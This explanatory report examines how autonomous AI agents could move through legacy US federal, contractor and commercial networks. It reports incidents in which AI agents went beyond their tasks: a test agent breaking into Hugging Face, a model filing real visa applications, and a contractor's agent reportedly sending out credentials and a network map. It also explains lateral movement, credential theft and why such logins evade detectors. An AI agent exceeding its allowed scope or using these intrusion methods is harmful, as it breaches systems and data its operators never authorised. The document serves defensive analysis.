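# Legacy government networks, contractor access and lateral movement as paths for autonomous software intrusion

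## How federal networks, contractors and commercial systems are connected

An autonomous intruder is an AI agent (a program built around an AI model that takes actions on computers by itself) that breaks into systems with little or no human direction, whether or not anyone intended it to. In July 2026 an agent under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it as a warning to hospitals, financial firms and public utilities. US federal agencies also have reason to worry, because many depend on old computer systems and on networks with weak internal barriers, and they share work with private companies whose staff use both government and commercial machines. How far an agent could move between government, contractor and commercial systems depends on how they are connected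 and who looks after each.

### Networks, identities and control

A network is a group of computers that can exchange data. Some of those computers are servers, which supply files, email, web pages or databases to the others. In a typical office, employees' laptops connect to a few servers, and a firewall at the edge of the network allows only certain connections to and from the internet. Administrators can also put similar barriers inside the network, dividing it into parts and allowing only listed connections between them, which is called segmentation. Without segmentation, a computer in the mail room can often reach the payroll server, even if nobody in the mail room needs to use it.

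Reaching a server is easier than getting into it, because most servers require a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a computer. Credentials include passwords, cryptographic keys, smart cards and tokens. A token is a piece of data that a system issues after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again. A server can check a credential but usually cannot verify who is presenting it, so a copied password or token may work as well for a thief as for its owner. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* says that in government systems, an attacker with stolen credentials may at first look like the employee they were stolen from, and that the warning signs come later, when the account starts connecting to unfamiliar places.

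Programs also need credentials, and an account used by a program rather than a person is called a service account. Backup software, for example, has to read the files on every server each night, so its service account can open all of them. Because no person normally uses that account, it has no user who would notice a login at an odd hour.

On a Windows network, the domain controller is the server that checks everyone's logins. Because the other machines rely on it, whoever controls it can create accounts, reset passwords and open almost any machine. In commercial clouds, where customers rent computers in a provider's data centres, similar power comes from access to the control plane, the management layer that administrators use to create, change and switch off their systems. A person with full access to it can copy a server's disk or delete the server without logging in to that server.

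Two networks can also have a trust relationship, in which one accepts identities or connections that the other has verified. For example, an engineer might sign in at a contractor's office and then open an agency's application without a second login. Anyone who took over the engineer's account could open the application the same way. The first machine or account that an intruder controls inside a network is called a foothold, and moving from there to other machines, accounts or networks is called lateral movement.

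### Who runs federal systems and who protects them

Each federal civilian agency runs its own network, and the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section makes the head of the agency responsible for its security. This duty covers systems that a contractor or another organisation operates on the agency's behalf, as well as information that others hold for it. Agency heads delegate the work to a chief information officer, who designates a senior security officer. Each agency must test its security controls at least once a year.

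The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* section gives two officials authority over agencies' information security. The director of the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, oversees security policy. The secretary of homeland security supervises how agencies carry it out and can issue binding directives to them. In response to a serious threat, the secretary may order an agency to take any lawful action to protect a system, including one that a company runs for the agency. The secretary may also search for threats inside federal systems without telling the agency beforehand.

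These Homeland Security powers do not cover national security systems, a category that includes systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons. They also do not cover other military and intelligence systems whose compromise would have a debilitating effect on their owners' missions. These exclusions depend more on what a system does than on which department owns it. Routine payroll or personnel software does not become a national security system merely because a military mission depends on it. The U.S. Code's *National security systems* section again makes the head of the agency that controls a system responsible for it, but under separate standards that follow the president's direction. If an intruder crossed from a civilian system to a military one, the responders on each side would therefore follow different rules and report to different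 superiors.

The Pentagon divides its networks by secrecy. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) manages the shared backbone, and DISA's *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide*, in its March 2023 version, lists three main data services:

- NIPRNet, for sensitive but unclassified information
- SIPRNet, for information up to secret
- JWICS, for top secret and specially restricted intelligence information

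NIPRNet is easier for an outside intruder to reach than SIPRNet or JWICS. An older service description, DISA's *SBU IP*, covers email, web services, file transfer and protected access to the public internet. The Pentagon keeps SIPRNet and JWICS isolated from outside networks, a design known as an air gap, but some information still crosses. The DISA guide sets out an approval process for "cross domain solutions", which are controlled interfaces that move files, email or other data between security levels, either automatically or by hand. It sets out another for a gateway between SIPRNet and other federal agencies. Isolation removes the open path from the internet, but the networks' safety still depends on how well these few connections filter the data passing through them.

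The military chain of command is responsible for defending Pentagon networks. The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command (DCDC), part of US Cyber Command, leads this defence and divides the networks into 45 areas of operations. The commander or director of each area must defend it. Federal News Network's *Cyber Command’s order creates ‘inflection point’ for DoDIN* put the total at 3.5 million endpoints, which are devices such as laptops, phones and servers.

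A contractor may run a whole system for an agency, keep federal information on its own corporate network, or send employees to work on the agency's machines. The agency head's legal duty covers the systems and information that the company handles on the agency's behalf, while contract clauses set out what the company itself must do. At the Pentagon, a military service or other component must authorise an unclassified contractor network before it connects, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency authorises classified ones. Only a Pentagon component can request the connection, so every approved link has a government sponsor. This process governs connections between networks, but a person with accounts at both a contractor and an agency also links the two, and a network diagram may not show that link.

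Agencies also rent computing from commercial clouds. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of these services and approves them for government use at several levels. The High level suits sensitive but unclassified data, according to Poulson's *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, which describes a one-dollar pilot subscription that the Federal Communications Commission took out in July 2026. The provider generally protects the data centres and underlying software, while the agency decides who gets an account and what each account may do. FedRAMP approval does not relieve the agency head of the legal duty, which extends to systems that other organisations operate for the agency.

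Even when legal responsibility is clear, staff may not know whom to call. In late October 2026 an intruder got into Department of Agriculture databases in an externally hosted cloud. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the department, said it had been a struggle to find the right contacts because some former colleagues had left or been affected by staff cuts, according to MeriTalk's *USDA Official*. The account does not link the intrusion to an AI agent, but the delay would matter more against a faster intruder. After the Hugging Face intrusion, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said that a company should not be selling to the government if it cannot react to AI attacks as fast as machines carry them out, MeriTalk reported.

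Cloud providers' staff are another link between commercial and government systems. ProPublica's *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers* revealed in July 2025 that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department systems. US citizens with security clearances, called "digital escorts", supervised the work, but many lacked the technical skill to tell whether the changes the engineers asked them to make were harmful. ProPublica later reported that the government changed its policy after the investigation.

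### Three kinds of autonomous intruder

An AI agent can reach systems it should not have access to in three quite different ways, and each affects where a defender should look.

An attacker-directed agent works for a person or group that has chosen the target. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an AI coding agent against roughly 30 government and industry targets. Kovalsky, who works for Netskope, a security vendor that sells products to counter this threat, writes in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* that humans stepped in at only a handful of decision points. The case broadly resembles earlier state espionage, carried out with a new tool, so the agency's existing assumptions about who would attack it and why still hold.

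Those assumptions fail for a stray test agent, which begins with a legitimate task and goes beyond its operators' intended target. The Hugging Face intrusion is one example. A much milder one, which involved no break-in, occurred at the State Department. During Anthropic's internal tests, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy did not work and the model went to the real website instead. Between May and August 2026 this produced 20 incomplete visa applications, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega*. The State Department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. No one had picked the department as a target, so intelligence about hostile groups would not have predicted the visit.

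An unapproved agent can enter a network without a break-in if a legitimate user connects it without permission. In the leading example, which is disputed, WIRED reported in October 2026, citing unnamed sources, that an employee of the consulting firm Accenture had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system on NIPRNet that several intelligence agencies used. The employee had given the agent login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* (2026) recounts that this gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the security controls of the normal login. The agent reportedly ran for two months and appears to have sent the employee's credentials, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website.

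Accenture said that an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. It did not name the investigators or make clear whether it was denying the connection itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026), and the Pentagon would not comment on its systems. There is no public sign that hackers used the exposed material or reached a classified network. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker whom WIRED consulted, described a slower route into classified networks. Developers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to those networks, so staff could themselves carry code across an air gap that behaves normally in testing but does something malicious on the other side.

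If WIRED's sources are right, the agent had valid credentials as soon as it was on the system, so a firewall at the network's edge would have had no basis for blocking it. Agencies would have to detect the agent from its activity. Many organisations would struggle to do this. FedScoop cites a Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin in which 44% of organisations surveyed had minimal or no visibility into the activity of AI agents.

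### The warning of August 2026

Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) warned that ageing networks, poor separation between systems and heavy reliance on contractors could let an AI agent move from one environment into another before defenders noticed. The article drew on interviews, mainly about stray test agents, with former officials and security specialists at Black Hat and DEF CON, two hacking conferences held in Las Vegas each August.

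Leslie Nielsen, head of security at the email security company Mimecast, said some federal infrastructure is so large and old that it contains forgotten parts an agent will eventually find. Nielsen also said contractors may keep their federal and commercial systems separate, but the same employees can use both, so a way into one could lead to the other. Michael Leland of the browser company Island thought civilian agencies outside national security work were especially exposed, because some have neither the staff nor the infrastructure to contain an intruder.

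Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Homeland Security body that helps defend civilian networks, described another way an intrusion could begin. An agency might hire or build an AI agent to test its own defences, and the agent might move laterally into a system outside the test. The agent would start inside the agency, with permission to attack something. Agencies are already experimenting with agents that retrieve information and take actions, although the government-wide hackathon that the General Services Administration was preparing would keep its prototypes away from restricted data and live systems.

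The article also quotes Ellen Boehm, a senior vice president at the security vendor Keyfactor, who called a comparable federal incident "pretty likely" and put the odds at "seven out of 10". This was her own judgement in an interview, and she gave no calculation to support it. The article gives no deadline for the forecast and doesn't define what would count as comparable. A 70% chance within a year is a very different forecast from a 70% chance within ten, and an agent that fills in visa forms on a real government website is a far smaller event than one that breaks in and moves from machine to machine. Without those details, the figure is best read as a sign of how worried one well-informed vendor was.

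Most of the others interviewed also work for companies that sell security products or invest in them, which is a reason for some caution about the general alarm. But several played down the novelty of the threat, which does not obviously help their sales. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress expected an agent's intrusion to unfold much like one by a human at a keyboard, and David Weston of Microsoft said the response was still basic security practice. The Hugging Face agent had found exposed systems, stolen credentials, gained higher privileges and moved between connected environments, all of which human intruders have done for years. An agent can do these things faster, try many more routes, and continue long after a person would have decided the target was not worth the effort.

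## How an intruder moves from one machine to the next

Human intruders and AI agents move through a network in much the same way. They explore it from a machine they can already access, collect credentials, work out where those credentials are valid, log in to another machine, gain higher privileges if they need them, and repeat the cycle from there. The usual names for these stages come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit MITRE that groups intruders' methods by goal.

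### One turn of the cycle

An intruder who has just taken over an employee's laptop usually knows little about the network behind it. ATT&CK uses the term "discovery" for learning about that network. Most large Windows networks list their users, computers and groups in a directory called Active Directory, and ordinary employee accounts can read most of it. The laptop also holds clues, such as saved connections, shared folders and documents that describe other systems.

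The next stage is "credential access", the theft of account names and passwords. Besides its owner's password, a computer may keep tokens for anyone who has logged in recently, and people leave passwords in scripts and text files. MITRE's *Credential Access* notes that legitimate credentials also let an intruder create more accounts, which still work if the owner of the stolen account changes its password.

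Stolen credentials work only on machines that accept them, so the intruder compares the stolen accounts with the machines it found during discovery. A payroll clerk's password may open only the payroll system, while a technician's may open every laptop in the building. Logging in to another machine with a stolen account is one form of lateral movement. MITRE also lists exploiting a software flaw on the other machine, taking over a session that a user has left open, and misusing the tools that administrators use to install software on many computers at once.

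If the account has few rights on the new machine, the intruder looks for a way to get more, which ATT&CK calls "privilege escalation". More rights usually expose more credentials, including those of other people who use the machine, and the intruder can then try these on further machines and repeat the process. At some point a careful intruder also sets up a way back in that will survive a restart or a password change, which ATT&CK calls "persistence".

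The stages don't always come in this order, and an intruder who steals an administrator's credential early can skip some of them. Nothing in the cycle requires a human. Most stages produce text, such as a list of machines, a settings file or an error message, and AI agents routinely read text and decide what to do next.

In advisory AA23-059A, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) described a three-month exercise in which its red team, a group of authorised testers who imitate attackers, broke into a large critical infrastructure organisation at that organisation's request. The team found no easily exploitable service on more than three million internet addresses, so it sent deceptive emails to employees. Two of the first seven recipients let the team onto their workstations.

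The team read the directory from one workstation and found several ordinary employees with administrator rights on a document-sharing server. It tricked one of those employees too, and used that person's access to enter the server. An unnecessary setting made the server keep the login tickets of everyone who connected to it, which let the team capture the domain controller's ticket. With that ticket, the team obtained the key that the network uses to sign all its login tickets, which the organisation had not changed for over a decade. The team could then pose as any account at that site, and it went on to reach several other sites.

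### Networks as graphs

Whoever granted the employee rights on that server may have thought them harmless. The danger came from what else the server held, which a list of permissions, read line by line, does not show. John Lambert of Microsoft put it this way: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) quotes him to explain why defenders now draw their networks as graphs.

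A graph in this sense is a set of points, called nodes, connected by arrows, called edges. Each node is a machine or an identity, and an edge from A to B means that control of A gives control of B. If a chain of edges leads from a receptionist's computer to the domain controller, whoever takes over the receptionist's computer can, in principle, take over the network.

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built such a graph from four kinds of edge. A machine leads to each account that logs in to it, because an intruder on the machine can act as that account. An account leads to the groups it belongs to. Accounts and groups lead to the machines where they have administrator rights. They wanted to know how much of an organisation an intruder could take over from almost any desktop computer, whereas earlier researchers had used attack graphs to model software flaws and firewall rules,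 generally to find routes to a few valuable machines. They called the intruder's spread an "identity snowball", because the intruder uses the identities found on one machine to take over others, where it finds more identities to use.

Most edges exist because somebody needs them or once did. Removing one requires a change to the real network, such as taking an account out of a group or telling an administrator not to log in to a certain server.

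### A route from a contractor to a partner agency

Suppose an intruder has taken over the system that a contractor uses to manage its employees' computers. One of those employees maintains an old records server at a federal agency, which shares some applications with a partner agency. This invented route has five steps:

| Step | Move | What makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company system to contractor's laptop | The company system can install software on every employee's laptop. |
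| 2 | Laptop to federal remote-access gateway | The employee signs in to the agency from this laptop, and the intruder can use the same session. |
| 3 | Gateway to old records server | The employee has administrator rights on the server in order to maintain it. |
| 4 | Records server to domain controller | An agency administrator logs in to the server with an account that also controls the domain controller, and leaves a credential behind. |
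| 5 | Domain controller to partner agency | The partner accepts identities that this domain controller has verified. |

Two of these edges are slightly weaker than the definition requires, but both still let the intruder continue. Step 2 gives the intruder a connection through the gateway but not control of it, and step 5 gives access only to what the partner makes available to the first agency's staff.

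Because the route is a single chain, removing any one step breaks it, but the choices differ in how much they disrupt work and what they protect. The contractor could not do its job without step 3. Removing step 5 would protect the partner but leave the intruder in control of the first agency's network. Step 4 is the best one to remove. The administrator can manage the records server with a separate account that has no rights on the domain controller. This follows the rule of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its task needs. Work continues as before, and the intruder gets no further than the records server.

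Suppose the agency's backup software uses one service account to copy files from every server, including the records server and the domain controller. If that account's credential is also on the records server, the intruder can use it to read the domain controller's files, including the stored secrets the controller uses to check logins. The administrator's new habit closed the first route, but this second one leaves the domain controller just as easy to reach and exposes the partner agency again. To protect the domain controller, the agency must either fix the backup account as well or cut an edge that both routes share, such as step 3, and find another way for the contractor to work.

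Dunagan and colleagues found this problem at a much larger scale. They collected eight and a half days of records from one organisation in March 2007, covering 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and about 4.5 million edges. They then traced how far an intruder could get from each of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, and found that 981 of them gave access to more than 1,000 others. In a separate test on 100 machines, they assumed that credentials disappeared immediately after each login and that no login was ever repeated. Even then, the median intruder reached over 700 machines within a day.

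Two sensible-sounding rules for limiting access helped less than one might hope. When the researchers removed administrator rights from 167 large or powerful groups, an intruder could still reach over 1,000 other machines from more than 500 of the 1,000 starting machines. When they instead restricted powerful accounts to logging in on one machine each, the same was true of more than 776 starting machines. With both rules in place, it was true of over 240. Each rule removed many dangerous links between machines, but enough routes remained that didn't use those links.

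The program Heat-ray looked for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into separate pieces. It suggested changes, a reviewer accepted or rejected them, and the program used the answers to estimate which other changes would be practical. Over ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, the reviewer accepted 1,745 of 9,000 suggestions. Afterward, only 41 of the 1,000 machines still led to more than 1,000 others. It may be impossible to reduce that number to zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere.

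These results are calculations on a graph of one organisation, and nobody tested them by breaking into its machines. Firewalls could have blocked some of the routes, and software flaws, which the graph left out, could have added others. The data is also almost twenty years old, and administrators now have free tools that draw these graphs. Even so, Ngo cites a 2025 report in which about 70% of users in the surveyed networks had at least one path to the most critical accounts and systems. Ngo says these paths persist because of administrators' mistakes and logins that break the organisation's own policy. An administrator who signs in on the wrong computer can therefore open a new route in a network that was safe after its last review.

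### Why a valid login is hard to spot

An exploit makes software do something its designers did not intend, which often leaves traces that security software can look for, such as a malformed request, a crash or an unfamiliar program. An intruder who logs in with a stolen credential leaves only the record of an ordinary successful login. MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (2017) points out that intruders may avoid malicious software altogether for this reason. They may also choose accounts of people who have left the organisation, since those people are not around to notice anything odd. MITRE still updates the page's list of known cases, which now includes two campaigns in which attackers used AI.

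After logging in, an intruder can also use ordinary tools. Administrators routinely connect to other people's computers with software that comes with the operating system, and intruders use the same software. Larroche (2026) explains in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* that a rule that raised an alarm at every such connection would mostly flag administrators.

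In CISA's exercise, the red team first moved around undetected, then deliberately did 13 things that should have provoked a response. Ten of them did not, including using a stolen administrator account to spread between workstations and using another to enter the domain controller. Antivirus software did remove a well-known malicious file, and someone isolated a machine that was reading the whole directory. Four users reported a simulated ransomware attack, which was easy to notice. The organisation's defences worked best against activity that looked suspicious in itself. CISA advised the organisation to pay more attention to who was accessing what, from where and when.

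Large organisations produce so many unusual logins that it is hard to follow that advice just by looking for them. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied 15 months of logins between machines at Dropbox, the file-storage company. Even after they filtered out routine automatic traffic, flagging every connection with no recent precedent would have raised over 24,000 alerts, or more than 1,600 a month. The causes included people returning from long holidays, starting new jobs, or taking their turn at fixing a system they rarely used.

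Hopper, a detector built by Ho and colleagues, examines chains of logins instead of single ones. It reconstructs which earlier login probably led to each later one, and so whose machine the chain started from. It then looks for chains that both switch to somebody else's credentials and reach a machine that the original user had not been using. In the five-step example, the move from the records server to the domain controller would meet both conditions, because the login uses an administrator's account and the contractor's employee has no reason to use the domain controller. Each login might look normal by itself, since the administrator often logs in to the domain controller.

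The logs do not always show who started a chain of logins. If both the contractor and the administrator were recently on the records server, either could have made the next login. In such cases Hopper ranks chains by how rare their connections are and raises an alert only for the most suspicious chains.

Ho and colleagues tested the detector on one exercise by Dropbox's red team and 326 simulated attacks. It caught 309 of the 327, with about nine false alarms a day. The best earlier detector they tried would have raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks. Nine of the 18 misses came from errors in the records about machines and their owners. The other nine attacks used only connections that the legitimate users had made before. Intruders could not always hide this way, because 37 of 50 employees whose machines served as starting points had no route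 to a high-value server that avoided rare connections.

Dropbox was a favourable place to test Hopper because it already limited what each employee could reach. Where ordinary accounts have broad rights, an intruder may never need to switch credentials, and Hopper would have nothing to detect. The researchers also assumed an attacker who makes each move by hand, and explicitly excluded malware that spreads by itself. An AI agent falls somewhere between the two. If it logs in with stolen credentials, it creates the same kind of record as a human would, so Hopper should be able to detect it too, but the Dropbox study did not test that.

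Later results are a reason to be cautious about this whole family of detectors. Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, re-tested three other widely cited ones on public data and found that their published scores were much too good. Some of the original tests had left out large numbers of harmless logins, which made the malicious ones easier to find. In Larroche's version of one dataset, from a real network of about 16,000 machines, 702 of some 370 million events were malicious. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless events would raise about 370,000 false alarms and at most 702 correct ones.

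On that dataset, the best of the three detectors had an average precision of 0.09%, compared with a published 32%. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different settings of the detector's sensitivity. On a second, simulated network, all three did about as well as guessing when picking out lateral movement specifically. Larroche did not re-test Hopper, and these scores are not directly comparable with Hopper's results, because Ho and colleagues counted an attack as caught if any one of its logins raised an alert. That method is reasonable because, as Larroche also notes, an analyst who finds one malicious login can often uncover the rest.

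### What repeated tries change

If most moves go unnoticed, an intruder can fail at a step and still continue. Suppose instead that the intruder gets only one try at each of the five steps in the example, and that each try has a 50% chance of working. The chance of completing the route is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%, which is low enough to give defenders some comfort.

If each try has a 50% chance of working and the intruder gets four independent tries per step, the chance that all four fail is 0.5 to the fourth power, or about 6%. Each step therefore succeeds about 94% of the time, and five steps in a row succeed about 72% of the time. In general, if each try works with probability *p* and the intruder has *k* independent tries at each of *n* steps, the chance of completing every step is (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*)^*n*.

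Persistence matters even more when the steps are hard. If each try at a step has a 10% chance of success, a single attempt at the whole route succeeds once in 100,000 times, but allowing 20 tries per step raises the chance to 52%. An AI agent can keep going where a person would give up, and its operators can run several copies at once, so the number of tries depends mainly on the cost of computing and how soon someone stops the intrusion.

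But the formula gives zero if *p* is zero at any step. If four steps each work 94% of the time and a fifth never works, the route never works, however often the intruder tries. Removing an edge therefore forces the intruder to look for another route, whereas making a step harder only delays a persistent intruder.

Assuming that tries are independent also favors the intruder. A 50% chance could mean that a method works at random half the time, or that half of all agencies have the weakness it exploits. In the second case, repeating the method at an agency without the weakness would not help. If all five steps were like that, the chance of completing the route would stay at 3% however many times the intruder repeated the same methods. Trying a different method helps more than repeating the same one, though two methods can fail for the same reason.

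CISA's red team failed in its first attempt to move to a central software-distribution server, then succeeded with a different method. It also obtained scrambled copies of the passwords for 610 service accounts but could not recover any of the passwords. These were hardly 610 independent chances, because the organisation had given all its service accounts strong passwords.

Failed attempts can also reveal the intruder. Suppose that defenders notice one failed attempt in five and immediately shut the intruder out. With up to four attempts per step, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing the route falls from 72% to about 35%. An agent that makes many noisy attempts could therefore do worse than a patient one if defenders are watching and can act quickly. In CISA's exercise, defenders were not watching closely enough.

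It is often hard to know whether a step is closed to an intruder. Near the end of the exercise, the red team tried to log in to one of the organisation's most sensitive systems with passwords it had found, but a request for a second proof of identity stopped it. The team had thought of possible workarounds, but the first phase of the exercise ended before it could try them.

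## How old systems create openings

A legacy system is one still in use whose hardware, software or design is outdated or that its maker no longer supports. Some of these systems could not have stopped CISA's red team by requiring a second proof of identity, because their software lacks that feature. Intruders also benefit from a system's age in several other ways, some of which put much newer machines at risk.

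### What changes as a system ages

When a maker ends support for a product, it stops checking it for flaws and stops issuing patches to fix them. Any flaw found later stays unfixed for as long as the product is in use. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed intruders enter through unsupported devices to reach the modern systems behind them.

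Old software may also lack modern login methods. *Information Technology*, a July 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes one system that supports neither advanced encryption nor multi-factor authentication. Without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, anyone who steals a password can log in with it.

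Old protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, also create openings. Some date from a time when designers trusted everyone on the network, and they send passwords in readable or weakly protected form that an intruder can copy and reuse. If one old machine cannot use a newer protocol, administrators may leave the old one switched on in other machines so that they can still communicate with it, and those machines then accept the weaker method too.

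An intruder on an old machine may also leave fewer traces. Many organisations monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records what programs do and raises an alarm at suspicious activity, but old operating systems often cannot run it. In June 2026 a CISA programme manager, Matt House, said the agency had finished helping federal agencies install EDR, according to MeriTalk's *CISA’s CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment*. In his reported remarks, House did not say how many older machines still lack it.

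Agencies cannot patch or monitor machines they have forgotten. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to list their networked devices, such as building controls and laboratory equipment, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that 15 of 22 civilian agencies had made a list and only seven had met all the requirements, which include keeping the list current and recording details such as software versions. When the housing department installed a new tracking system, it found more than 160 devices that the old one had not reported, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges OMB to Update IoT, OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). NASA officials told GAO that searching for devices with tools that send queries across a network can disrupt sensitive equipment.

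Agencies could remove most of these weaknesses by switching the old system off, but other systems may depend on it in ways that nobody has fully documented. The Department of Energy, for example, is moving several functions off a 25-year-old personnel system before it makes a formal plan for the rest. The Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts since 2001 to modernise its health records system and is now on its fourth. Managers have reason to wait, because a failed replacement of a tax or hospital system could do more immediate harm than an intrusion that may never happen.

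### How much of the government runs on old systems

Nobody knows how many legacy systems the government has. OMB does not require agencies to identify their legacy systems, and agencies define the word differently. The Pentagon calls a system legacy when it is due to retire within three years, so a very old system with no retirement date would not count.

GAO had no full count of old systems, so it asked 24 large agencies to name those most in need of modernisation. They named 69, which GAO scored on 16 attributes. The 11 with the highest scores were between 23 and 60 years old and cost about $754 million a year to run. They handle work such as tax processing, patient records, biometric data and the operation of dams.

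Eight of the 11 systems use outdated programming languages, and at least four have hardware or software that its maker no longer supports. Seven have known security flaws that the agencies cannot fix without modernising the system. Eight cannot adopt zero trust, a design in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network.

A system's age can be misleading, because agencies often replace the hardware and keep the software. The Pentagon's contract management system, for instance, was 60 years old, but its oldest hardware was only two. An Interior Department system that supports dams and power plants was 23 years old, as was its oldest hardware, and none of its hardware, software or operating systems was supported.

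The scores are also a poor guide to where an intruder would go. Of the 100 available points, up to 15 depend on running costs, labour costs and potential savings, and up to 10 on the year the system began. No attribute measures how many other systems a system connects to or whose credentials it holds. An intruder could therefore reach the domain controller through a cheap, obscure server with a low score.

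The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their 2025 IT budgets, on running and maintaining existing systems. That money covers nearly new systems as well as old ones, and GAO says it is uncertain how much goes to legacy systems. WLRN's *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026) nevertheless describes roughly this share as the cost of outdated technology.

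Only three of the 11 systems had a full replacement plan, with milestones, a description of the work and arrangements for the old system. Six had partial plans, and two, at the Pentagon and the Department of Energy, had none. Work had already begun on seven of the eight systems that lacked a full plan. Several agencies said they were waiting for money or for a contract, and Pentagon officials said a 2015 plan had been passed over for higher priorities.

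In an earlier GAO review in 2019, agencies named 65 systems in need of modernisation. By February 2025 they had finished 28 and had not started on three. They had finished three of the ten that GAO considered most critical, and the health department did not expect to finish another until 2035. A Treasury inspector found that the IRS had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of the 107 systems marked for retirement.

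Nothing yet forces agencies to plan better for replacing old systems. GAO urged OMB in 2016 to make them identify the systems that need replacing, and after nine years without action it asked Congress to consider requiring plans by law. Congress had not passed such a law by February 2026, according to GAO. MeriTalk's *GAO: Weak Oversight Jeopardizes Federal IT Investments* reported that OMB has also stopped carrying out legally required reviews of agencies' IT spending, citing a lack of resources.

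### The 2026 order on edge devices

In February 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices" by firm deadlines. These devices sit on the boundary of a network and direct or filter its traffic. They include firewalls, routers and the gateways through which employees connect from home.

Edge devices make good footholds because outsiders can reach them and they have privileged access to the internal network. Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, said no single incident had prompted the agency's directive on unsupported edge devices, according to Federal News Network's *CISA tells agencies to identify, upgrade unsupported edge devices* (2026).

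The Hacker News' *CISA Orders Removal of Unsupported Edge Devices to Reduce Federal Network Risk* (2026) sets out the following steps, to which the table adds approximate dates:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Update outdated software on devices whose makers still support them |
| May 2026 | Find unsupported devices and report them to CISA |
| February 2027 | Replace unsupported devices that are on CISA's list |
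| August 2027 | Replace all other unsupported edge devices |
| February 2028 | Set up a process to find edge devices continuously and track when support ends |

CISA keeps its list of devices private. Agencies may postpone the immediate updates if installing them would disrupt a critical function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that the directive also covers contracts for managed network equipment and for services that companies host for an agency, so an agency that pays a contractor to run its firewalls must still comply. CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, but it and OMB track compliance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026).

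It is unclear how many devices agencies have removed. In October 2026 a council of federal security chiefs was running a "sprint" to see how quickly they could deal with unsupported edge devices using existing resources, according to ExecutiveGov's *Acting Federal CISO Michael Duffy Sets 4 Cyber Priorities* (2026). The inventory deadline had passed five months earlier.

Even full compliance would leave a large gap. CISA says unsupported equipment should not be anywhere on a federal network, but the directive sets deadlines only for equipment at the edge. Those deadlines do not cover the old records server in the example of the contractor's route, because it sits well inside the agency.

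### Old systems in a red-team exercise

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, shows how several of these weaknesses can combine. CISA's red team spent about three months attacking another critical infrastructure organisation, which had asked for the test. Deceptive emails failed, but the testers found an old, unpatched service on a public web server and a hidden tool that someone had left there, probably during an earlier security test. They used the tool to get in.

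The organisation's security staff had already warned managers about the outdated software, and the managers had accepted the risk. Staff later put a filter in front of the server but set it to record attacks without blocking them.

The testers could use the web server to open a shared file store holding hundreds of users' personal folders. Such a file store normally treats the administrator of a connected machine as an ordinary user, but the organisation had switched that protection off because several legacy systems could not work with it. Once the testers had full control of one connected machine, they could read everyone's files. They found 61 private keys and a file containing a working password. Two of the accounts they obtained had full control of hundreds of servers. The testers also controlled a domain controller about two weeks after entering the network.

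None of this required breaking into the legacy systems. To keep a few old machines working, the organisation had weakened a store that newer machines also used. In the graph, that setting created an edge from any connected machine to hundreds of people's credentials. An inventory of only the old machines would have missed most of the danger.

The testers later took advantage of outdated Windows servers, which by default let ordinary accounts look up who had administrator rights on them. They used this information to choose an account that could open a database fed by industrial equipment, and then to enter two more parts of the network. They never found a route to the network that held the equipment itself.

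The organisation also had some machines with an old operating system and no endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, and the testers stayed on them undetected for the whole exercise. Elsewhere, after CISA told the organisation about the flaw in its web server, defenders spent several weeks removing the testers and at one point left them with only four machines.

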